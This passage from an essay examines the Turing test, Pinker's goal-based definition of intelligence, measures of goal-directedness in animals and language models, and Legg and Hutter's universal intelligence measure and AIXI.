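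In other settings people do somewhat better than chance. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a bot. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group discussions told humans from AI systems with 72 per cent accuracy. The AI systems' messages were more than three times as long as people's.

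A pass might mean that the machine's messages are just like a person's, or that judges are missing real differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 3,800 human judges. Instead of holding live chats, each judge read two written answers to questions about short stories, one from a person and one from a model. Judges found GPT-5's answers harder to identify than GPT-4's, but still did better than chance. A simple statistical program using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from people's with about 92 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 was also much better than people at identifying GPT-5's answers.

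Pinker is right that human observers miss a lot, but a more observant judge wouldn't necessarily make the Turing test a better test of intelligence. A judge who identifies a machine by how it uses commas learns little about what it can do beyond the fact that it isn't human.

### Block's look-up machine

Even a perfect score might not show that a machine thinks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written a good reply to everything a judge might type first, then to everything the judge might type after each of those replies, and so on until the hour is over. The machine just looks up what the judge has typed so far and prints the reply it finds. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

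Nobody could build a machine that stores a reply to every sensible series of remarks a judge might type. Suppose the judge types a hundred words, which takes a few minutes, and at each point ten different words could sensibly come next. The programmers then need replies for about 10^100 series of remarks. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so even at one reply per atom, they would need a hundred billion billion universes. For an hour-long conversation in which the judge types 1,500 words, the number of series rises to 10^1500.

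How much this matters depends on what the test is for. A definition has to be right in every possible case, including cases that could never arise in practice. If thinking just means passing the test, Block's machine thinks, and most people find that absurd. His example therefore counts against the test as a definition and as a strict sufficient condition. It also counts against any definition based only on whether a system attains its goals. Turing's wording doesn't exclude the machine, since he asked whether "imaginable" computers could do well in the game, and people can imagine this one.

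The example is a much weaker objection to Moor's view. When we take a machine's conversation as evidence, we only have to consider explanations that could be true, and a giant table couldn't be. LLaMa-3.1-405B stores 405 billion numbers, which comes to fewer than 10^13 binary digits at the usual precision. That is so far below 10^100 that the model must produce most of its replies by some process that needs less storage than looking them up. The size of the table doesn't show whether that process amounts to thinking. A program might also pass a short test with a large collection of simple tricks that falls well short of a complete table.

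### Seagulls and breakfast cereals

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the test is too hard. A judge could ask contestants to rate how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a new breakfast cereal. People can answer at once, and their ratings tend to agree. Their answers come from a lifetime of hearing words, seeing adverts and eating breakfast, rather than from any reference book. A judge could collect ratings from a group of people beforehand and see which contestant's answers were closer to theirs. French thought such questions would expose any machine that hadn't experienced the world as people do, however intelligent it was.

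Robert French compared the Turing test to one devised by islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They decide that a thing flies only if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Their test identifies seagulls well but wrongly excludes other things that fly, such as helicopters and bats.

Turing had already accepted that a thinking machine might fail the test, so French's argument does not refute him, but it does count against treating failure as proof that a machine can't think. French's prediction has held up less well. Language models learn many human associations from enormous amounts of text, without having the experiences behind them. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to identify a model. But French probably had subtler differences in mind than the ones their judges looked for, and some of those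 remain. Segersven and Henttonen mention a Turing test among rock climbers in which a model got the facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, two AI researchers, went further in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). One of their two main complaints was that the game is a badly designed experiment, since a machine succeeds when judges fail to find a difference, and judges can fail simply because they aren't very good. Jones and Bergen partly answer this by including ELIZA. The judges usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they could notice at least a large difference. GPT-4.5 also won much more than half its games, which would be very unlikely if the judges were guessing at random.

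Their other complaint was that passing the test is the wrong aim for engineers. Someone trying to pass it has to make a computer worse at arithmetic and better at small talk, but most people would rather have a machine that does what they can't. That seems hard to dispute as advice to engineers. Pinker similarly asks why anyone would copy human intelligence in a machine. But general intelligence isn't a bad concept just because this is a bad test for it.

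### The AI effect

Once machines can do a task, people often stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, which is known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Chess is the usual example. In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, many people said it was only searching through a lot of moves very fast.

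Turing remarked on the same thing in 1948, when he wrote that a person who has worked out a machine's rules no longer sees intelligence in it. This is awkward for Proudfoot's reading, because it implies that a machine could become less intelligent when its programmers publish an explanation of how it works. She can answer that only the average judge's reaction counts, but the average judge's ideas change too.

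People who believe in AI often accuse sceptics of unfairly changing the criteria for intelligence once machines meet them, and sometimes they are right. But changing a criterion can be reasonable. Suppose a school admits pupils by a vocabulary test because children who read a lot tend to know more words. If the school learns that a tutor is selling the list of words, it should drop the test, which no longer picks out keen readers. It would not be justified in dropping the test because it dislikes the children who are passing.

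Chess was a test like this. Researchers valued it partly because they expected that a machine would need broad abilities to play it well. Deep Blue showed that it didn't. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't play draughts. People who stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence were correcting a mistaken belief about what chess requires. But it is evasive to say that Deep Blue wasn't good at chess because it was "just computing". Brains may be computing too, and the score of a match doesn't depend on how the players chose their moves.

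A sceptic who gives up a criterion should therefore be able to say what it was supposed to indicate, how a machine met it without having that quality, and what would count instead. If ordinary people are supposed to be intelligent, they should be able to meet the new criterion too. A sceptic who can't name anything that would count is no longer making a claim that evidence could test. The same applies to people who set aside a benchmark as soon as a model does well on it.

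Sceptics can meet most of these demands in the case of the Turing test. Block, French, and Hayes and Ford all published their objections decades before a language model passed, so they weren't reacting to the result. The results also provide direct evidence that the test is a poor guide to ability. GPT-4.5 won twice as often when it was told to play a shy young person who used slang, though the instruction didn't add to its abilities. GPT-4o can write computer programs and translate between dozens of languages, but it did no better than ELIZA, which can't do either.

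But people who used to cite chatbots' failures in the Turing test as evidence that machines can't think need to explain why passing it is no evidence that machines can.

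## Intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment

The Turing test compares machines with people, so we can't use it to judge whether a bacterium or a chess program is intelligent. Pinker's own definition, on which an intelligent system is one that can use information to reach a goal in some environment, doesn't mention people and can apply to anything. But we have to define its three parts more exactly before we can say what it covers.

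The environment is the easiest part of the definition. It has to include the rules that determine what an action leads to, as Pinker's basketball example shows. Suppose a team protecting a lead holds the ball for 28 seconds before shooting. This safely uses up time in American college games, where a team has 30 seconds to shoot, but it gives the ball to the opponents in the NBA, where a team has 24. The players move in the same way in both games, so nobody could judge the strategy just by watching them.

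### Romeo and the iron filings

The idea that intelligence involves reaching goals is much older than AI. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James contrasted Romeo, who wants to reach Juliet, with iron filings near a magnet. If nothing is in the way, both move in a straight line. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it, even though there is a way round the edge. When Romeo comes to a wall, he climbs over it or finds another route. With the filings, James wrote, "the path is fixed", but with the lover "it is the end which is fixed". This suggests that we can test whether something has a goal by putting an obstacle in its way and seeing whether it finds another way to the same end.

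In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow applied a similar idea to machines in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards some final condition, such as hitting a moving ship. A clock isn't purposeful in this sense, although its maker had a purpose, because it doesn't work towards a final condition. A homing torpedo is purposeful because it detects how far off course it is and steers to reduce the error, a process engineers call feedback.

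In 1976, Newell and Simon similarly took general intelligence to mean that a system can, in any real situation, behave in ways that suit its ends and the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes the strength to lift a fallen tree off the road, but includes the ability to work out how to move it with a rope and a car. Pinker's phrase "use information" makes the same distinction, so his definition is close to one that AI researchers already had.

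### Using information

A tree's rings contain information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use them to decide anything. Information in this sense is only correlation, which lets anyone who knows the rings make a better guess about the rain. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) proposed a way to find out which correlations a system depends on. They break the correlation between the system and its surroundings, leave everything else alone, and measure how much worse the system then maintains itself.

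One of their examples is a population of birds that hide food and remember where they put it. If we moved each bird to another bird's forest, the birds and the forests would be the same as before, but the memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more birds would starve within the year. Rocks moved from field to field would crumble no faster. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy from warm water, but if we moved it to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air, it would be about as strong an hour later. It depends on its surroundings for energy, but it doesn't depend on information about them.

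Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a system's entropy, which is roughly how widely its possible states are spread out, to measure how well the system maintains itself. A living bird has low entropy because its atoms have to stay within a tiny fraction of their possible arrangements, and its entropy rises when it dies and decays. Viability is the negative of entropy. The value of the information is the system's viability after some chosen time, minus what its viability would have been if the correlation between the system and its environment had been scrambled. They admit that entropy is an imperfect measure, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy and it might not change if one turned into the other.

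Scrambling part of the information shows how much of it matters. In a simulation, they placed a food-seeker in the middle of a row of five locations, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The food-seeker starts out knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. But it can eat anything in its own location or the ones next to it, so it gains nothing from knowing which of the middle three locations has the food. It only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or within reach, and these have probabilities of one fifth, one fifth and three fifths. That takes

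$$-\tfrac15\log_2\tfrac15-\tfrac15\log_2\tfrac15-\tfrac35\log_2\tfrac35\approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

The other 0.95 bits are accurate but useless.

Information can also do harm. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. It would live longer if we scrambled its information, because it would then sometimes bump into food by accident. The mutant uses information, so using information is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on what a system uses the information for.

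Their measure assumes that it is for survival, which doesn't suit a chess program, since a program that loses every game lasts as long as one that wins. To apply the test to Pinker's definition, we can replace survival with whatever goal we are interested in. For example, we could show the program positions from other people's games instead of its own and count how many fewer games it wins. Kolchinsky and Wolpert are wary of this because the information would then be meaningful to the scientist who chose the goal, rather than to the system. Pinker wouldn't mind, since he thinks that goals always come from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also concede that a scientist has to choose their measure of survival. They defend the choice on the grounds that a system almost always has to stay in existence to achieve anything else. (The homing torpedo is an exception.)

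### Having a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. We can apply physics, as we do with a falling stone. We can rely on the thing's design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. Or we can take what he called the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever serves those desires. If we assume that a chess program wants to win, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen, even though nobody can predict its next move from the currents in its circuits.

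Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He pointed out that we could say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. That description fits everything the lectern does, but it doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already expect.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese to its left or its right, and goes one way or the other. To find out how well "it wants the cheese" predicts its behaviour, they consider mice with every possible level of competence at getting cheese, from hopeless to perfect. Each of these imaginary mice is as random as it can be at its level of competence, so that the comparison assumes nothing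 else about it. They pick the one that best matches the real mouse and calculate how much better it predicts the mouse's choices than guessing at random would:

$$\text{score}=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here d is what the real mouse does, n is the number of options, and π_β(d) is the probability that an imaginary mouse with competence β would do the same. The average is over the real mouse's behaviour. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-matching imaginary mouse does too, and the score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5, which is 0.19 with natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that ignores the cheese scores zero.

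The same method can handle several goals at once, which Pinker's definition requires. Researchers can give each outcome a number that combines, say, the mouse's food and safety, instead of recording only whether it gets the cheese. But somebody has to decide how much weight to give danger relative to food. Two satnavs may recommend different routes because one treats a €5 toll as worse than ten extra minutes on the road and the other doesn't. We can't call either one less intelligent until we know what the driver prefers.

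Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. One of their examples replaces the mouse with a stone that can't move. Since the stone can't get closer to the cheese, doing nothing is the best it can do, so it behaves exactly as it would if it wanted the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues had already dealt with this case, because their measure gives zero to anything that can't affect the outcome.

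The same behaviour can fit many goals, which is a harder problem. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it would be satisfied with the legal rights to the cheese. We can separate some of these goals by changing the situation. If the mouse ignores the cheese after a meal of seeds, it probably wanted food. But there are always finer distinctions that nobody has tested, and MacDermott and colleagues' score depends on which ones the researcher thought to include. They accept this and treat the score as evidence about a system's goals, so a low score may only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong goal. This seriously limits our ability to discover goals, but it doesn't limit Pinker's definition, which is always relative to a stated goal. We can say that a mouse is good at finding cheese and good at staving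 off hunger without knowing which it wants.

### From a stone to a language model

Six systems show what the definition covers.

| System | Supposed goal | What happens if we scramble its information | Can it get round obstacles? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stone rolling downhill | Reach the valley floor | Depends on what we scramble | No |
| Thermostat | Keep the room at 20 °C | The room gets too hot or too cold | Only if changing the heating is enough |
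| Bacterium in a sugar gradient | Reach more sugar | It swims in random directions | Rarely |
| Chess program | Win | It plays moves that suit other positions | Yes, on the board |
| Table of perfect chess endings | Win | It plays moves that suit other positions | Yes, in the endings it contains |
| Language model | Unclear | Its replies don't fit the questions | Depends on the goal |

The stone is hard to exclude. It rolls in a particular direction because of the slope beneath it, and if each stone rolled as though it were on some other hillside, few would reach the valley floor. Stones therefore seem to need information about the slope, even though they still roll down when we move them to another hillside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this problem because their goal is survival, and a stone survives equally well at the top and at the bottom, but the problem returns once we allow any goal.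 MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same trouble, since assuming that a rolling stone has the goal of being lower predicts its direction much better than chance does.

Dennett would compare predictions based on the stone's supposed goal with predictions based on physics, rather than with chance. From gravity and the shape of the hill, we can already predict everything that we could predict from the goal, and more. James would look at what happens when the stone rolls into a hollow on the way down. It stays there, even if it would only have to climb a few centimetres to get out. Saying that the stone's goal is to go downhill at every moment would only describe a fixed path and call it a goal.

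A thermostat uses information to keep a room at a set temperature. We can tell because the room becomes uncomfortable if we connect the thermostat to a sensor in another building. When someone opens a window, it keeps the heating on for longer. McCarthy credited thermostats with simple beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. Critics see the thermostat as a reason to reject the definition, because calling it intelligent seems absurd.

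The usual reply is that intelligence comes in degrees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence almost as Pinker defines intelligence, except that they require many goals and environments. They accept that even the simplest thing that uses information to achieve goals will succeed in some environments. The reply seems right, but it matters how we measure the degrees. A thermostat is better than a person at keeping an ordinary room at 20 °C, so if we measure intelligence only by success at that task, the thermostat is more intelligent. The person is more intelligent only if we also consider other goals, or rooms where the boiler has broken down or somebody has hung a coat over the sensor. So even to explain why a person is more intelligent than a thermostat, Pinker needs some way to take many situations into account.

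The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for longer when the sugar around it is increasing, and changes direction more often when the sugar is decreasing. This requires it to compare the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. It follows moving sugar well, but it would probably fail James's test. If a membrane let sugar through but kept bacteria out, the bacteria would tend to collect against it, much as the filings press against the card.

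A chess program has to deal with obstacles because its opponent keeps creating them. Chess also shows why the definition has to include the goal and the rules. In one variant, players try to lose all their pieces. A program built for ordinary chess would play this variant terribly, even if it made the same calculations.

The look-up table is a real counterpart to Block's imaginary conversation machine. Chess programmers have worked out the result of perfect play from every position with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion positions, and stored the results in a database. A computer that uses the database just looks up the result of each available move and picks the best, and no player could do better in those positions. The computer uses information about the board to attain a goal, so it seems to meet Pinker's definition.

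A language model is a difficult case because it isn't clear what its goal is. In the essay that Aaronson posted, Pinker said that GPT-3 was built to extend text, which people aren't particularly good at, whereas people use language to express and understand intentions. GPT-3 was superhuman at extending text but, in Pinker's view, wasn't equipped to express or understand intentions. Measuring how well a goal predicts the model's text can't tell us which goal it has. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, any system that always responds to the same input in the same way looks perfectly goal-directed if we say its goal was to produce exactly those outputs.

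Today's models usually receive a goal in their instructions, but we can't always tell from this what they are doing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, to find its way through simple mazes to a goal square, one step at a time. It made more mistakes in mazes that were bigger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

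Then Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key where it was. The model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three quarters of its few wrong moves were towards the key. In a different maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of attempts. The model's moves fit two descriptions. Its only goal may have been to reach the goal square, with the key sometimes distracting it, or it may have had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys.

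### Luck and effort

Someone who wins the lottery attains a goal, but nobody thinks that winning took intelligence. This fits Pinker's definition of intelligence as an ability, since one success is poor evidence of an ability. The scrambling test also distinguishes luck from intelligence, because shuffling everything the winner knew about the world before she chose her numbers would not have changed her chances.

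Repeated trials also help show whether the mouse is aiming for the cheese. Suppose it goes to the cheese in 16 trials out of 20. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time is about 47 times as likely to produce that exact series of choices as one that chooses at random. Success is weaker evidence of aiming for a goal when more ways of behaving lead to it. In a simulation by MacDermott and colleagues, a program had to reach a target on a grid without falling off a cliff. When they made the target larger, the program's score for aiming at it went down, though it was still choosing the best possible moves.

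Failure can mislead us as well, because a system may have an ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this. In one task, language models had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. They could measure the blocks only with an unreliable ruler, but could measure as often as they liked. Everitt and colleagues first tested separately how accurately each model could measure a block, and used this to calculate how tall its towers should be if it made full use of that skill. They then worked out

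$$\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of choosing at random}}{\text{result with full use of its skills}-\text{result of choosing at random}}$$

Suppose random choices give towers 15 cm tall on average, and a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds towers as tall as its measurements allow.

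Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in the spring of 2025 scored below 1. They estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger one, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging instructions helped only a little. All these models are now out of date, but the distinction between having an ability and using it still matters. On Pinker's definition, a model that could build the tallest tower but doesn't measure properly still has the ability, so judging it by its poor tower would underestimate its intelligence.

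### Does finding the goal presuppose intelligence?

To judge how intelligent a system is, we need to know its goal. But with Dennett's method, we infer the goal by assuming that the system acts sensibly. A mouse that walks away from cheese could be a stupid mouse that wants cheese or a clever one that wants to avoid it. Pinker's definition may be circular after all if we have to assume that a system is intelligent to identify the goal we use to judge its intelligence.

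Often we don't have to infer the goal, because someone has chosen it. The makers of a chess program decided that it should win, and the rules of chess define winning. Examiners also choose the goal when they set a problem. This fits Pinker's view of goals, and it is enough to define an ability, because we can give a system a goal and see whether it attains it. This approach works less well for animals, or for an AI system that may have picked up goals in training that nobody intended.

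In those cases we can try to work out the goal and the competence together. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence instead of assuming that the mouse is clever. We learn almost nothing from one walk along the corridor, but a hundred walks rule out many combinations of goal and competence. For example, if the mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is, then neither wanting nor avoiding cheese explains its behaviour. Some ambiguity remains, because a mouse that always walks away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always walks towards it, and so gets the same score. We would have to try the mouse in other situations. For example, if it climbs over something to get away from the cheese, it is unlikely to be making a mistake.

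An agent's goal is harder to infer when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If the first moves away from it, the second has to decide whether the first has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. That depends on what the first expects the second to do, which depends in turn on what the second expects of the first. These calculations soon become impractical, so it may be impossible in practice to work out what each agent wants when many agents react to each other.

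Looking inside the system can also help. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to read the language model's internal activity as it moved through the mazes. The probes could reconstruct a rough map of where the model and the goal square were, and several of the model's upcoming moves. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This kind of evidence could distinguish a mistake from a different goal. If a system moves away from the goal square but towards where its internal map puts the goal, it is probably mistaken about where the goal is.

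Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly consider both internal representations and dispositions to act in discussing whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that the models meet key conditions set by several philosophical theories of representation. That would support the claim that the models satisfy the "information" part of Pinker's definition, but a system can represent the world accurately without having goals.

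Rajcic and Søgaard point out that looking inside a system may bring the circularity back, because some researchers train their probes on systems they have already decided are pursuing goals and hope the probes will recognise other cases. Arghal and colleagues' probes are less open to this complaint, because the researchers could check the reconstructed map against the real maze without first deciding what the model's goal was. The circularity therefore seems to be a practical difficulty in studying unfamiliar systems rather than a flaw in the definition.

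### Function and mechanism

Pinker's definition describes only what an intelligent thing does, so it is functional, although he offered it as a mechanistic one. He had just set aside the g factor for explaining no more than horsepower does, but his definition doesn't explain how anything works either. A small petrol engine and a team of horses may have the same horsepower but work differently, just as a grandmaster and the table of chess endings may attain the same goal equally well by completely different processes.

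His explanation of "use information", as computing with logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities, comes closer to describing a mechanism. It rules out magic and luck, and probably the stone. It is unclear whether it rules out the table. Programmers made the table by working backwards from every possible checkmate, which took a great deal of logical computation, but a computer using it only has to look up the answers. If the computation has to happen when the system acts, the table isn't intelligent, even though it never makes a mistake. If earlier computation counts, the table is intelligent, and so is Block's conversation machine. The same question applies to the bacterium, since natural selection produced its responses before it was born.

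A truly mechanistic definition would list the processes that make a system intelligent. One candidate is search, as when a chess program examines sequences of moves and replies and picks the best one. Another is pattern matching, as when a doctor recognises a rash because she has seen many like it. A third is a learning rule, such as the one engineers use to train neural networks, which adjusts the network's settings slightly after each error in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Pinker mentions a few more. In his reply in the exchange that Aaronson posted, he says that Einstein worked by visualising physical situations and manipulating equations, and in his essay he suggests that AI might need a store of knowledge and a way to reason with propositions.

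None of these is present in every case. Deep Blue relied heavily on search but didn't learn as it played. Language models get most of their abilities from a learning rule that engineers apply before anyone uses them. The bacterium compares two concentrations, and the table only returns stored entries. Feedback is probably the best candidate for something they all share, since each responds to what has changed since it last acted. But the float valve in a toilet cistern uses feedback too, so feedback alone can't explain Deep Blue's skill at chess.

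Defining an intelligent system as one that uses any mechanism on a list would require explaining why search belongs on the list and rusting doesn't. The obvious explanation is that only search helps a system use information to attain its goals, which is the functional definition again. The mechanisms may therefore have nothing in common except what they are useful for. Sundials and wristwatches likewise have only their function in common, and people still consider the concept of a clock coherent.

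Newell and Simon kept the two kinds of definition apart. They described general intelligence by what it does, then proposed as a separate hypothesis that a system has the means for it if and only if it can store and manipulate symbols. Researchers have argued about this hypothesis ever since, and many think neural networks are evidence against it. They can debate it only because Newell and Simon left symbols out of the definition. Otherwise, a neural network that could do everything a person does would have been unintelligent by definition, and nobody would have learned anything about how intelligence works.

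Pinker could reasonably accept all this and say that his definition only identifies what scientists need to explain, and that the explanations will differ from one gadget to the next. But he can't then object to AGI just because people define it by what it can do, since he defines intelligence the same way. His stronger objection is that every goal and every environment calls for a different intelligence, so there is nothing general to define.

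## From one goal and environment to many: can generality be defined?

In the essay that Aaronson posted, Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that there will therefore be no AGI. But speaking Finnish is also a different skill from speaking Swahili, so in the same sense there are as many fluencies as there are languages, about 7,000, and some people speak six. Similarly, even if success at each goal in each environment counts as a separate intelligence, we can ask how many of these intelligences one system has.

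Pinker's argument goes wrong by moving from a premise about strategies to a conclusion about the systems that choose them. In his basketball example, holding the ball for 28 seconds is smart under college rules and stupid under NBA rules, because a strategy suits a particular goal and environment. But a coach who moves from a college team to an NBA team can read the new rules and change the strategy.

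A system can be general even if its goals come from outside it. A taxi driver gets a new goal from every passenger and pursues them all with the same brain. A general system also doesn't have to foresee everything, since a system that could would have no need to learn. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and concluded that intelligence is partly the ability to deal with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They pointed out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

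Legg and Hutter defined intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is close to Pinker's definition, but it also requires breadth. Pinker may still be right that engineers will only ever build narrow gadgets, but his definition of intelligence doesn't imply this, so he would need evidence about how such systems work.

### Solomonoff's predictor and Hutter's agent

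Mathematicians had been developing a normative model of general intelligence for nearly sixty years when Pinker wrote that no logician had ever outlined one. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) trace the model to Ray Solomonoff, who published a general theory of prediction in 1964.

Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computer program that reproduces the data so far. It gives each program a weight of one half multiplied by itself once for every bit (binary digit) of the program's length, so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much. Then it lets the programs vote on what comes next. Suppose the data are 2, 4, 6, 8. One rule that fits is to double the position in the sequence, which makes the next number 10. Legg and Hutter give another rule that also fits:

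$$2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$$

Here k is the position in the sequence, and the second rule gives 58 as the fifth number. If the shortest program for the first rule takes 10 bits and the shortest for the second takes 30, the first has about a million times as much weight, so the predictor gives 10 a high probability. If the next number turns out to be 58, the first rule is ruled out and the second gets a much larger share of the total weight, so the predictor can recover from its mistake. When it predicts a string of 0s and 1s that some program generates, the number of mistakes has an upper limit that depends on the length of the shortest such program.

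An agent has to act as well as predict. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's theory with decision-making in an ideal agent he called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. For each action it could take, it works out what might happen next in each of those environments, what it would do then, and so on. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

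Legg and Hutter describe a game that shows what this involves. The player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. After a long run of double heads, a sensible player suspects that the coins are biased and switches to guessing two. AIXI would start by giving some weight to both possibilities, along with every other computable one, and would change its guesses as the evidence built up. It would also take into account that some actions are worth trying for what they reveal.

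So there is a normative model of general intelligence in the sense Pinker asked for. It describes how an ideal agent would pursue a goal in an environment it doesn't yet understand.

### Universal intelligence

AIXI is an ideal, and most of the systems people want to compare fall far short of it. Legg and Hutter proposed a score for any agent, which they called universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

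The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is one environment, including the rules that decide when the agent gets a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
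- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, written for some chosen general-purpose computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

The formula has no separate symbol for the goal because the goal is part of the environment. Legg and Hutter couldn't assume that every agent understands instructions, so they borrowed a method from animal trainers, who can't tell a dog what they want but can give it a treat for doing it. Legg and Hutter can set any goal by changing what earns a reward. The formula therefore adds up an agent's results across Pinker's list of goals and environments.

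The score ranks some simple agents as most people would. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that records which actions have earned rewards after each observation, usually repeats the best one, and occasionally tries one at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue, which plays superb chess but can't exploit even the simplest pattern in anything else. An agent that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. In a playground game, resting at the bottom of a slide earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down and gets a much larger one. Only an agent that looks ahead will keep climbing.

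Legg and Hutter didn't know how well people would score on their measure of universal intelligence. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and they wondered whether people might score little higher than some learning programs. If so, universal intelligence is a coherent measure, but it may not measure what people mean when they call humans generally intelligent.

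### The choice of reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Suppose there are only two environments, a card game and a maze. On a machine with a built-in instruction for shuffling cards, the card game might take 2 bits to describe and the maze 5. The card game's weight is then 2⁻², or 0.25, and the maze's is 2⁻⁵, or about 0.031. On a machine with a built-in instruction for drawing walls, the lengths might be reversed.

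| Agent | Reward in card game | Reward in maze | Score when card game takes 2 bits and maze 5 | Score when card game takes 5 bits and maze 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.075 | 0.206 |

On the first machine, P's score is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.031, or about 0.228, which is three times Q's. On the second machine, with the same agents and the same games, Q scores nearly four times as much as P.

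The choice of machine can change the weights only by a limited factor. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines makes a description longer by at most the length of the translator. A 3-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of at most 8, but realistic translators are much longer, and a 100-bit translator allows a factor of about 10³⁰.

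Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents their measure ranks as more intelligent. They hoped the effect would be small for highly capable agents if people used only simple machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be, and its results are the most damaging to the measure.

A bad choice of machine does limited harm to Solomonoff's predictor. It may cause extra mistakes at the start, but the predictor sees the right answer each time and corrects itself. An agent sees only the results of its own actions. Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which AIXI starts out nearly certain that it will never get another reward if it departs from some fixed routine. It therefore follows the routine and never finds out whether this is true, unless it expects almost no reward from the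 routine and so has little to lose by departing from it. If the routine gets only every third prediction right in a guessing game with two possible answers, AIXI will do worse than someone tossing a coin.

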